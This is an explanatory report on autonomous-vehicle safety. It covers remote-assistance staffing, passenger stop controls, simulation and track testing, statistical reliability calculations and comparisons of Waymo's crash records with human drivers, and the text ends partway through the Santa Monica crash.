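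Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or about one agent for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo had refused to give San Francisco officials the staffing figure after the blackout. It was the only one of the seven companies with remote staff overseas.

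Whether 43 cars per agent is too many depends on how often the cars ask for help, which none of the companies disclosed. If each request takes 30 seconds to handle, an agent with 43 cars would be constantly busy if each car asked every 21 minutes. At that rate, 70 agents could answer 140 requests a minute. If all 3,000 cars asked at once, the last would wait about 21 minutes, assuming that any agent could help any car. Adding staff in proportion to the fleet wouldn't shorten that wait, because simultaneous requests would increase too.

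### How long a passenger or car waits

A remote stop involves at least two delays: the network delay and the time a person takes to understand the situation. Axios reports that network delays varied between companies and that each company seems to set its own limit for what is safe. At 30 mph, a car travels 3.4 metres during a quarter-second delay, which matters a good deal when a remote driver is braking for a pedestrian.

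The human delay is much longer when a passenger asks an agent to stop the car. Smith waited "several seconds" for both Apollo Go's general support and Waymo's. If that means five seconds, a car at 25 mph covers 56 metres before the conversation begins. The agent then has to understand the problem and send the request before the car starts looking for a place to stop.

Waits like Smith's happen on ordinary days, but during an outage many passengers may need help at once. In the Wuhan outage of March 2026, a passenger named Lu told City News Service that he had spent nearly two hours in a stopped Apollo Go car on a ring road while large trucks sped past on both sides. His video shows the in-car system repeatedly disconnecting his calls. He got through on a separate hotline, waited nearly an hour for a specialist who never came, and then called the police. Passengers need a way to stop a car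 or get out of one that doesn't depend on a support line.

### When remote staff are wrong

A remote assistant who gives the software a wrong answer can undo a correct stop. For example, a car may stop for a school bus and send a query to the assistant because it can't detect whether the bus's lights are flashing. If the assistant misreads a blurred image and answers that they aren't, the car may drive past children. The answer would then have the same effect as a command to release the car from its stop, which the assistant has no authority to give.

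Outsiders can't calculate an error rate because the companies haven't disclosed how often staff step in, but even a low rate would matter. If each of 3,000 cars sent two questions a day and staff answered one in 1,000 wrongly, they would give six wrong answers a day. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that NHTSA is investigating whether Waymo's school-bus fix worked. Investigators in a case like this need the questions the cars sent and the answers staff gave, because new driving software won't correct a human mistake.

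Passengers can get wrong information too. AP reported that one stopped car in Wuhan displayed a message saying staff would arrive in five minutes. Nobody came, and when the passenger pressed the SOS button, staff told him help was on its way. He opened the door and got out by himself.

Companies can limit the damage by making it easier for remote staff to stop a car than to release one. When a car has stopped for a school bus or an officer, the software could require a second person to approve its release, or keep it stopped while its sensors still detect flashing lights. Either measure would delay the car, and a second approval would also lengthen the queue when many cars need help.

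### The Cybercab investigation

NHTSA opened an investigation of the Cybercab on 3 September 2026, the day Tesla began commercial rides in Austin. The opening document, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets all applicable Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS). The agency wants to examine the process and data behind that certification, including how much Tesla relied on deciding that some standards don't apply to a car without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors.

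Zoox instead obtained an exemption from the standards for its own vehicle. *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026) quotes Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, who thinks the case probably shows that the agency is "super frustrated with Tesla".

The federal investigation that Potter describes as a probe into the vehicle's behaviour is about certification, and doesn't test whether the car stops when a passenger asks. It is still relevant to that question because Cybercab passengers have only the controls that Tesla provides, and all of those except the mechanical door release need electrical power. In a conventional car, a front-seat passenger can sometimes grab the wheel or reach a brake if the driver collapses. A finding that Tesla certified the Cybercab correctly wouldn't establish that its passenger controls are good enough.

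### Checks on a passenger stop control

An assessor can run most of these checks on a closed track before trying the milder ones on public roads.

- Press the control at several speeds and measure the time and distance until the car starts to slow and until it stands still. Report the worst results as well as the average.
- Block every stopping place along the route. The car should reach a fixed limit and then stop in its lane, and if it is still searching after several minutes, it has failed.
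- Check that the passenger gets a response at once, as the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium recommends. It can be a spoken message or a noticeable slowing.
- Cut the mobile connection and press again. Repeat with the touchscreen frozen and with no phone in the car. A control that needs an agent's confirmation deserves particular attention here.
- Ask people who have never ridden in the car to stop it without reading the instructions. Include blind passengers, people with limited hand strength and people who don't speak the support staff's language.
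- Brush against the control, lean on it and let a child play with it, then count the false activations.
- Order a stop just before a level crossing, in a tunnel and beside a fire station, to see whether the car clears the dangerous place first and then stops.
- Leave the stopped car on a slope and remove its power. The consortium asks for a way of holding the car still that doesn't depend on the vehicle keeping its power.
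- Have a remote assistant tell the car to continue while the passenger's emergency request is still in force. The car should stay where it is until someone with the authority to release it has checked on the passenger.
- Compare the car's log with a stopwatch and a video. The log should show when the passenger pressed the control, which places the software rejected and why, and what any remote worker did.

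## Testing the software before it drives without a human

Developers usually test driving software in stages, starting with cheap tests that endanger nobody and moving on to more realistic, more dangerous ones.

| Stage | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Whether engineers have written down what the car must do, in a form somebody can test | Whether the car does it |
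| Scenario catalogue | Which situations the tests will cover | Situations nobody thought of |
| Simulation | How the software behaves in thousands of variations, including crashes | Whether the real car would behave the same way |
| Closed track | How the real sensors, brakes and tyres perform | Unscripted traffic |
| Public road with a safety operator | How the software handles people who aren't following a script | What would have happened without the operator |
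| Driverless, without passengers | Whether the fallback and remote staff can replace the operator | How the car responds to passengers |
| Release decision | Whether all the evidence together meets targets set in advance | Faults too rare for any of the tests to reveal |

Developers repeat this sequence many times. When a car fails on the road, engineers add the situation to the catalogue and rerun it in simulation.

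### From a requirement to a test case

Some requirements come from hazard analysis, such as the earlier requirement that the ADS keep the car stationary until it receives a valid release. Others come from traffic law. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu et al., 2026) splits Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and uses a language model to match each one to the road features and situations it covers. The model found about 95% of the correct matches, but roughly a quarter of its proposed matches were wrong. Its output is good enough for a first draft if a person checks it.

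A scenario catalogue turns requirements into situations with adjustable numbers. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built one for Autoware, the open-source driving software. For scenarios where another car cuts in, they extracted 11,701 real examples from recorded traffic and graded possible cases by how hard the driverless car would have to brake to avoid a collision. They left out trivial cases and those that demanded more than any recorded human driver had managed.

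The same grading works for an officer's stop command. If a car travelling at 30 mph takes one second to react, it must brake at about 3.4 metres per second squared to stop for an officer 40 metres ahead. At 20 metres it would need 13.6, which is beyond an ordinary car's brakes, so testers could not tell from a failure there whether the software can read a gesture.

A scenario catalogue can also help estimate overall risk. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, published in 2025, describes multiplying how often each scenario occurs by the chance of a crash and the harm a crash would do, then adding up the results. The estimate therefore leaves out the risk from any scenario missing from the catalogue. Liu and colleagues tested 14 driving skills, including responding to traffic lights and to pedestrians, but none involved an officer or anyone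 else directing traffic.

### Replays, reactive simulations and learned simulators

In the simplest simulations, the software receives a recording of a real drive, and engineers score the plan it produces. The plan does not affect what the software receives next. In a closed-loop simulation, the car's movements change its later view of the scene.

*Lao Siji* (2026) describes tests in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs real scenes and redraws them from wherever the simulated car has moved. The other road users in those tests still repeat their recorded movements. A recorded officer would lower his arm at the recorded time even if the car were about to hit him, whereas a real one would jump aside or wave harder. Such a test can show whether the software recognises a gesture, but it is a poor test of whether the car stays stopped until the officer signals it to go.

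Scores from recordings can also mislead. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites earlier research that found these scores didn't predict closed-loop performance, partly because small errors accumulate once the car acts on its own plans. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports an even weaker relationship than previous studies found and suggests that the cause is rare or uncertain moments, which include times when an officer overrides a green light.

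Newer simulators learn to generate scenes. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced its World Model, which is built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It produces camera images and lidar data. Engineers can change the weather with a typed instruction, rearrange the road users, or replay a recorded drive along a different route. Waymo could use it to simulate thousands of officers giving stop commands in places where its cars have never encountered an officer. But if a simulated officer gestures in a way no real officer would, the test measures the car's response to the wrong signal. Waymo's announcement gives no figures for how closely the generated scenes match real ones.

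One of the company's examples was a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. Two months later, a Waymo car drove into the flood in San Antonio. Besides generating a flood, engineers have to run the right version of it, in this case on a road with a 40 mph limit, and check that the car stops.

### Checking a simulator against reality

A simulator can give engineers false confidence by being easier than real driving, or waste their time by producing failures that wouldn't happen on the road, according to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* by Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026). The researchers reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality and found that only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement, such as how realistic the sensor data were and how the car then drove. More realistic images don't guarantee that a car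 will pass or fail the same tests in simulation as it would on the road.

Engineers can make simulated tests more realistic by replacing simulated parts with real ones. They may run the driving software alone in a virtual world (software-in-the-loop), add the car's real computer (hardware-in-the-loop), or put a whole car on a track and feed it virtual traffic (vehicle-in-the-loop). These labels don't specify exactly which parts are real, so an assessor has to ask.

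Liu and colleagues checked their simulated traffic against five years of Michigan crash data. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers. This close match supports the simulated traffic, but the study did not test sensing, because the researchers bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave Autoware the exact position of every object. A stop-command test run this way would not show whether the software can recognise the officer, which is the hardest part of the task.

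To check how well a simulator predicts a car's response to stop commands, a team can run the same cases on a track and compare the results. The overall rate of agreement isn't enough. If a car fails 5 of 100 cases on the track, a simulator in which it never fails would miss every failure but still agree with the track 95% of the time.

Comparing the shape of the car's path has a similar weakness. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) assesses a mixed virtual and physical test platform partly by how strongly its results correlate with real runs. The paths of two cars that slow down smoothly would correlate almost perfectly, even if one stopped a metre before the officer and the other a metre beyond him. The comparison therefore also needs to include the stopping position and the distance at which the software first recognised the order.

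Validation also has to fit the task. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that simulated conditions need validation against real data, and cites work that judges the gap between the two by the task. A rain model good enough for detecting lorries may be useless for reading an arm signal. Outsiders have few ways to check this, because existing schemes for judging simulators rely largely on what suppliers report about themselves, according to *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026).

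### From the track to an empty car

On a closed track, testers can stage dangerous situations without putting a person in front of the car. At the University of Michigan's Mcity track, Liu and colleagues mounted a dummy vehicle or a dummy child on robotic platforms low enough for a car to drive over. They tested a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system, at about 20 mph. The car passed all ten cases, five with a vehicle turning left across its path and five with a child crossing the road. The researchers present these runs as a demonstration of the method.

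A track test of stop commands would need a dummy whose arm moves convincingly. Even with a real car, the test would therefore include a simulated part, the dummy, which may matter most to the result.

A safety operator protects people during tests on public roads, but if the operator brakes as soon as an officer steps out, engineers can't see whether the software would have stopped the car. They can simulate afterwards what would have happened if the operator hadn't braked, and they can agree in advance how long the operator should wait when there is plenty of room. Encounters with officers are also rare. If a car met an officer directing traffic once every 5,000 miles, a team would need to drive about 1.5 million miles to collect 300 encounters.

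Removing the operator creates new risks. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) gives the example of a system failure, which the car must handle with a fallback manoeuvre that needs no human. Driving without passengers limits how many people a mistake can hurt, though it doesn't protect anyone outside the car. At this stage, a company can find out whether its remote staff notice a stuck car, how long they take to free it, and whether a police officer can reach the staff. Passenger stop controls need separate tests with people on board.

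### Why learned software is hard to verify

Engineers can tell what a hand-written rule will do by reading it. A neural network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training, and engineers can't look up which ones make the car stop for a raised palm. Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022) explains that proving mathematically that a system as complex as a driverless car can never fail takes too much computation. Testers therefore treat the software largely as a black box and judge it by what it does.

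End-to-end designs make this harder. Liu and colleagues could give Autoware the positions of other vehicles because it has a separate perception module. An end-to-end network may have no place to insert that information, so testers have to simulate everything its sensors would detect.

Learned software can also fail when the world differs from its training data. In March 2023 a Cruise robotaxi hit the back of an articulated bus. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Cruise said its model had estimated the position of the back of the bus from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had rejected lidar data that showed the correct position. A similar fault could appear when a fleet expands to a city where the police wear a different uniform.

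After any update, old test results may no longer apply. Retraining a network to recognise construction cones better may also change how it responds to officers. Waymo's school-bus fault appeared after a change to a different part of the software. Teams therefore need to rerun old tests after each update, including tests of functions they didn't mean to alter.

The same software can behave differently in two runs of the same test because of small differences in timing or sensor noise, so Liu and colleagues ran each case three times and counted a single collision as a failure. Three runs catch frequent faults but often miss occasional ones. A car that fails a particular case one time in ten will pass all three runs 73% of the time.

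### Searching for failures and estimating how likely they are

Random simulation is an inefficient way to find rare failures. Automated failure search uses a second program that adjusts the test to make the car fail. Stanford HAI describes three goals for such programs: finding any failure, finding the most likely failures, and estimating how probable failure is. For a car in a city, finding any failure isn't very informative, because there is always some unlikely combination of events that would cause a crash.

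In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tried two search methods on a commercial self-driving truck's planner. In their scenario, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the search program adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

| Method | Simulated runs | Share ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
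| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing, which rewards a learning program for causing likely collisions | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous runs | 300 | 3.1% |

Both programs were designed to find failures, so the percentages aren't crash rates. The method that found the most collisions isn't necessarily the most useful, because adaptive stress testing tended to find the same kind of failure repeatedly, while the diffusion method found fewer collisions but more varied and more probable ones. In four of the diffusion method's nine collisions, the truck would have needed to brake harder than it could, so better planning at that point couldn't have prevented the crash. The researchers attributed the other five to the planner. They didn't test whether any of the failures would occur in a real truck.

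A search for stop-command failures could vary the officer's position, the timing of a passing bus and the angle of the sun. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that such searches usually cover a limited part of the possible failures, so finding none is only moderately reassuring.

To turn biased tests into a probability, engineers use importance sampling. They make dangerous situations more common in the simulation and then give each resulting failure less weight:

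estimated failure rate = (sum of the weights of the failed runs) / (number of runs)

A run's weight is its probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the simulation. Suppose that a lorry hides the officer in one real encounter in 1,000, and engineers make this happen in half of 1,000 simulated encounters. Each of those runs has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If the car fails in 50 of them and in none of the others, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, or one in 10,000 encounters. The calculation saves computing time, but it needs good data about real traffic. If lorries actually hide the officer in one encounter in 100, the true failure rate is about ten times higher than the estimate.

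Liu and colleagues used this approach to estimate that Autoware would crash about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Autoware is research software, so the estimate is weak evidence about commercial robotaxis. Autoware passed only 6 of the 14 skill tests. It made the right decision in every traffic-light case but hit the pedestrian in 79% of the cases where someone crossed away from a crosswalk. A good score for stopping at red lights therefore can't replace a test with a person in the road.

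The longer simulated drives also revealed a harmful stop that the separate skill tests had missed. While turning left on a green light, Autoware stopped in the junction for a car on the crossing road. Its prediction software hadn't accounted for the other car's red light.

### The Chinese test of 20 driving systems

Jian and colleagues monitored 20 driving systems from research institutions at a national competition in China. More than half failed to yield properly to road users with priority, including emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic at junctions without signals, and pedestrians at marked crossings. Seventeen of the 20 crossed lane markings illegally.

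*OVPD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the same event, the 2025 OnSite Autonomous Driving Challenge. Real cars drove through 15 linked scenarios on a closed test ground while interacting with virtual traffic. In one, an ambulance hidden from view ran a red light as the car was turning left. In another, traffic had backed up beyond a junction, so the car had to wait at a green light to keep the junction clear.

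Jian and colleagues suggest that many systems represent other road users as physical objects to avoid, without recording who has priority. That would explain the failures, and the same weakness could make a car steer around an officer. But a system may also have included the rule and detected the ambulance too late. The scoring may also have contributed. In the formula that Zhang and colleagues give, rule compliance makes up only a tenth of the weighted score, so a team that broke rules could still score well if it did well on safety, comfort and efficiency.

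The results show that systems good enough to qualify for the final can lack a basic skill, and that testers have to check for that skill specifically. They don't show how often cars on public roads fail to yield, because the designers chose the scenarios to provoke violations and none of the systems was a commercial robotaxi. None of the 15 scenarios included an officer directing traffic.

### How Waymo decides whether to release software

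In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo published the company's twelve criteria for approving a release.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests |
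| Collision avoidance testing | Conflicts caused by others, compared with a reference model of good driving |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowing and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Compliance in test scenarios and in traffic |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
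| High severity | Foreseeable situations that could cause serious injury |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by their worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour, with deadlines for resolving them |
| Field safety | New hazards seen in service, and whether to suspend it |

Stop commands fall under several of these categories. Ignoring an officer should count against a car under rules of the road, and stopping for anyone who tells it to should count against it under impeded progress. It makes sense to examine both, since reducing one failure can increase the other.

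The owner of each method reports to a steering committee of senior staff, which makes a recommendation to a safety board. The board can approve a release with limits, such as a gradual rollout, a cap on the fleet's mileage, or fewer miles in cities where the company is less sure of the software. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although Favarò and colleagues write that a single event has sometimes blocked a release.

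The company sets its targets before each evaluation but doesn't include them in the paper, so an outsider can't tell how many times the software would have to miss an officer in testing before the company stopped a release. The people who decide whether to release the software and the independent reviewers all work for the company, which wants to launch it.

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) explains that the company applies this analysis before safety-relevant software updates. The August 2025 release that led to the school-bus recall presumably went through it. Nobody outside Waymo knows how many faults the process has caught, so one missed fault doesn't show that it is a bad process. But a broad review can miss a specific failure, such as a car moving off too soon, so stop commands need their own test plan.

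### How many successful stops are enough?

Suppose a car fails to obey an officer in a fraction p of encounters. If the trials are independent, the chance that it passes n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a claim of 99% reliability with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough trials that a car failing 1% of the time would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

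That means 299 trials without a failure. For 99.9% reliability, the same calculation gives 2,995 trials. Dividing 3 by the failure rate one wants to rule out gives approximately the same numbers. By the exact formula, the Tesla's ten passes at Mcity would support a reliability of only 74%, even if they had been independent trials of the same skill.

Whether 99% is good enough depends on how often officers give the cars orders. If each of 4,000 cars received one order a week, a 99% reliable fleet would fail to follow about 40 a week, and a 99.9% reliable fleet about four. At ten minutes a trial, the 299 trials for 99% would take about 50 hours on a track, and the 2,995 for 99.9% would take about 500. A team aiming for 99.9% will probably run most of its trials in simulation, so the strength of its claim will depend on how well it has checked the simulator.

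The tester has to set the number of trials and the number of failures allowed before starting. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 trials to support the same 99% claim. If the car fails and engineers change the software, the count starts again from zero. Even then, repeated attempts weaken the result. If a team tests ten versions that each fail 1% of the time, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass all 299 trials by luck.

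### Why similar trials prove less

The calculation assumes that each trial is an independent random sample of the encounters the car will have in service. Repeating one encounter 299 times, with the same officer in the same place at noon, shows only that the car handles that encounter. Software that can't recognise anyone in a long raincoat would pass all 299 trials if the officer wasn't wearing one.

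A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much evidence is lost:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the total number of trials, m is the number of repeats of each set-up, and r measures how alike the repeats are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose 300 trials consist of ten set-ups repeated 30 times each. If r is 0.5, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 19 independent ones and support a reliability of about 86%. If r is 1, they are equivalent to ten. Running 300 different set-ups once each largely avoids this problem, although a shared test site or dummy can still make the trials alike.

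If the car never fails, a team can't estimate r from the results, but it can use a measurement that varies from run to run, such as the distance at which the software recognises the order. If that distance hardly changes between repeats but differs a lot between set-ups, the repeats add little information.

The plan should therefore vary everything that might affect the result:

| What to vary | Four possible settings | A fault this could reveal |
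|---|---|---|
| Officer | Tall with crisp gestures; short with casual ones; left-handed; holding a radio | The software has learned only the textbook gesture |
| Clothing | Dark uniform; high-visibility vest; long raincoat; winter coat and hat | The software relies on the vest |
| Light | Noon; low sun behind the officer; dusk; night with flashing patrol lights | Glare or darkness hides the arm |
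| Obstruction | None; half hidden by a car; hidden by a bus for three seconds; hidden by a lorry for a minute | The software forgets the order |
| Speed | 15, 25, 35 and 45 mph | Recognition comes too late at higher speeds |

These settings produce 1,024 combinations. A carefully chosen set of 16 includes every possible pair of settings, such as a raincoat with low sun, and a set of 64 includes every group of three. Such sets find faults efficiently, but they overrepresent unusual conditions. For the reliability figure, the team should draw its 299 trials at random in proportion to how often the conditions occur on the road, or weight the results to correct for the difference, as in importance sampling.

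To pass a trial, the car should stop before it reaches the officer and move off only after a valid release. A car that stopped for every raised arm could still pass, so the team also needs trials with people who are hailing taxis, waving to friends or pretending to be police. In those trials, the car should slow down if it is unsure but not stay stopped in the road.

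## What crash records can and cannot prove

Once a fleet has driven enough miles, its owners can calculate its crash rate from its record instead of estimating it from tests, and compare it with that of human drivers. The comparison is stronger evidence when the fleet has driven more miles and when the human figures come from similar driving.

### How many miles without a death?

Suppose a fleet has fatal crashes at a rate of R per mile, and each crash is independent of the others. Its chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−Rm). As in the earlier calculation for stop-command trials, a claim with confidence C that the true rate is below R needs enough miles to bring that chance down to 1 − C:

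e^(−Rm) = 1 − C, so m = −ln(1 − C)/R

The US death rate has been between 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). For an R of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 250 million miles.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation concluded in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that developers couldn't prove a car safe by test driving alone before selling it. American drivers had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars more than 12 years of non-stop driving at 25 mph.

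A commercial fleet can cover that distance. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026. Early that year they were driving more than 4 million miles a week, and at that pace the total would have reached about 360 million by early December.

Driving 250 million miles proves the claim only if nobody has died. One death raises the requirement to about 395 million miles, and two raise it to about 525 million. Waymo includes deaths in its "serious injury or worse" category but doesn't report them separately, saying it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

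The requirement also depends on the choice of R. The national rate counts deaths on all roads, including rural highways. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, provides a closer match. It counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in four urban areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, which lowers the requirement to about 136 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. A count of zero or one for Waymo would be hard to explain by luck, though a count of two might not be, so a separate figure for deaths would already be informative.

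### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Less severe crashes are more common, so a fleet needs fewer miles to show a difference in how often they happen. Waymo's latest results, announced in September (Waymo, 2026), include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
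| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car or its human-driven equivalent | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |

Waymo built the human benchmark from police crash records and mileage data for the counties where it operates. It kept only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. It then gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes per mile.

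It also counted crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. If two human drivers hit each other, both vehicles count toward the human rate, just as a Waymo car counts once when somebody hits it. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with the number of human crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

About 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police, so Waymo raised its benchmark for human drivers to compensate. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The adjustment is open to dispute, but most of the advantage remains without it.

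The 95% figure rests on very few events. Waymo's cars had 55 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark predicts, which implies about three against an expected 58. If the benchmark is exact, a 95% confidence interval around three crashes puts the true reduction between about 85% and 99%. Waymo uses police reports to confirm how badly people were hurt and marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the report. Three more confirmed cases would lower the reduction to 90%. The advantage is therefore large, but small changes in the figure between updates mean little.

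### Other measurements of the same fleet

Teoh and colleagues handled unreported crashes differently. They read the companies' accounts of 977 incidents between 2021 and 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company name on the car. They kept 736 incidents and judged that such a person would have called, or might have, in only 22% of them.

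Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but that figure is based on two crashes.

The results for rear-end crashes are especially relevant to stop commands. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, but the confidence interval extends from 65% less often to 3% more often. The study gives good evidence that Waymo's cars brake for the vehicle ahead, but much weaker evidence that they avoid surprising the driver behind.

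Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, according to a summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with people driving recent models with modern safety equipment, so better cars explain little of the difference. The reinsurer Swiss Re did this research with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent.

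### The main objections

Waymo's cars drive on mapped city streets in places with little snow, and its benchmark can't adjust for the time of day. The choice of benchmark can also matter a lot. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the one in the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Part of the difference arises because Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and gives more weight to busy districts, while the IIHS figure covers a wider area that includes Oakland. Waymo's injury rate was about 76% below the benchmark in the IIHS study and 90% below it in Waymo's own results, so both comparisons favour Waymo, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

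Empty cars also lower the injury count, since they have no occupants to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured this effect across all operators that report to the federal government. Among crashes above a set severity, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the 28% rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell about as much as injury crashes did. That is strong evidence of fewer crashes, but empty cars probably still account for some of the reduction in injuries.

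Critics also object that the average human is too easy to beat. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and Streetsblog USA (2026) called it a "way too low" bar. Nobody can directly calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers, because their total mileage is unknown. But to match Waymo, they would need an injury rate less than a fifth of the average. Teoh and colleagues accept the average as a legitimate baseline but warn that beating it doesn't make a car "safe".

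Pooling every software version since the service began is a more serious problem. If a faulty release doubled the injury rate for eight weeks at 4 million miles a week, Waymo's overall advantage would fall only from 82% to about 80%, and few people would notice. Waymo says that splitting the miles by release would leave too few for a reliable comparison. That is true for serious injuries, but it also means that the overall record can't prove that software installed last week is safe.

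Waymo cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, as evidence about deaths. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the simulations cover only crashes that human drivers caused, so they can't reveal new kinds of crashes that only software would cause.

Waymo or its partners produced much of this research. IIHS analyzed the data independently but used Waymo's mileage and crash descriptions. A company would find it hard to hide a serious crash from police, injured people and insurers, so outright concealment is unlikely to explain differences this large. The results apply only to Waymo, because other operators publish little or no mileage. IIHS president David Harkey called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless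 cars crash less often than people* (2026).

### What companies have to report

Most of these comparisons rely on a federal order that has required companies to report crashes since 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies if the automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. A company has five days to report a crash that involves a death, a trip to hospital, a deployed airbag, a towed vehicle, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. It reports less serious crashes monthly, generally when damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, it must still report if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object.

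A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully can face penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. In 2024 Cruise settled with NHTSA after failing to report fully on a crash involving a pedestrian.

NHTSA's crash-reporting order doesn't require companies to report mileage, and they can ask the agency to keep three things confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. An investigator needs those details to look for a faulty software release or a case where the car misread an officer's signals.

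Towing is a poor measure of crash severity, because a company may tow an automated car after light damage if it can no longer drive itself. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, and 159 in which the other vehicle was. The written accounts also omit details. Of the 512 reports that named a police agency elsewhere on the form, at least 237 didn't mention police in the account. Trends are unreliable too, because the $1,000 threshold took effect in June 2025 and removed many minor crashes from the count.

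Waymo's crash comparison leaves out some of the harm that a badly chosen stop can do. If a driverless car brakes suddenly and two other vehicles collide while avoiding it, the company must report the crash even though neither vehicle hit its car. Waymo excludes such crashes from its comparison to stay consistent with police data, which don't count untouched vehicles.

### The child struck in Santa Monica

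On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The crash happened at about 8:30 a.m., when the car was empty after dropping off a passenger, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press. The girl ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo (2026) says its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

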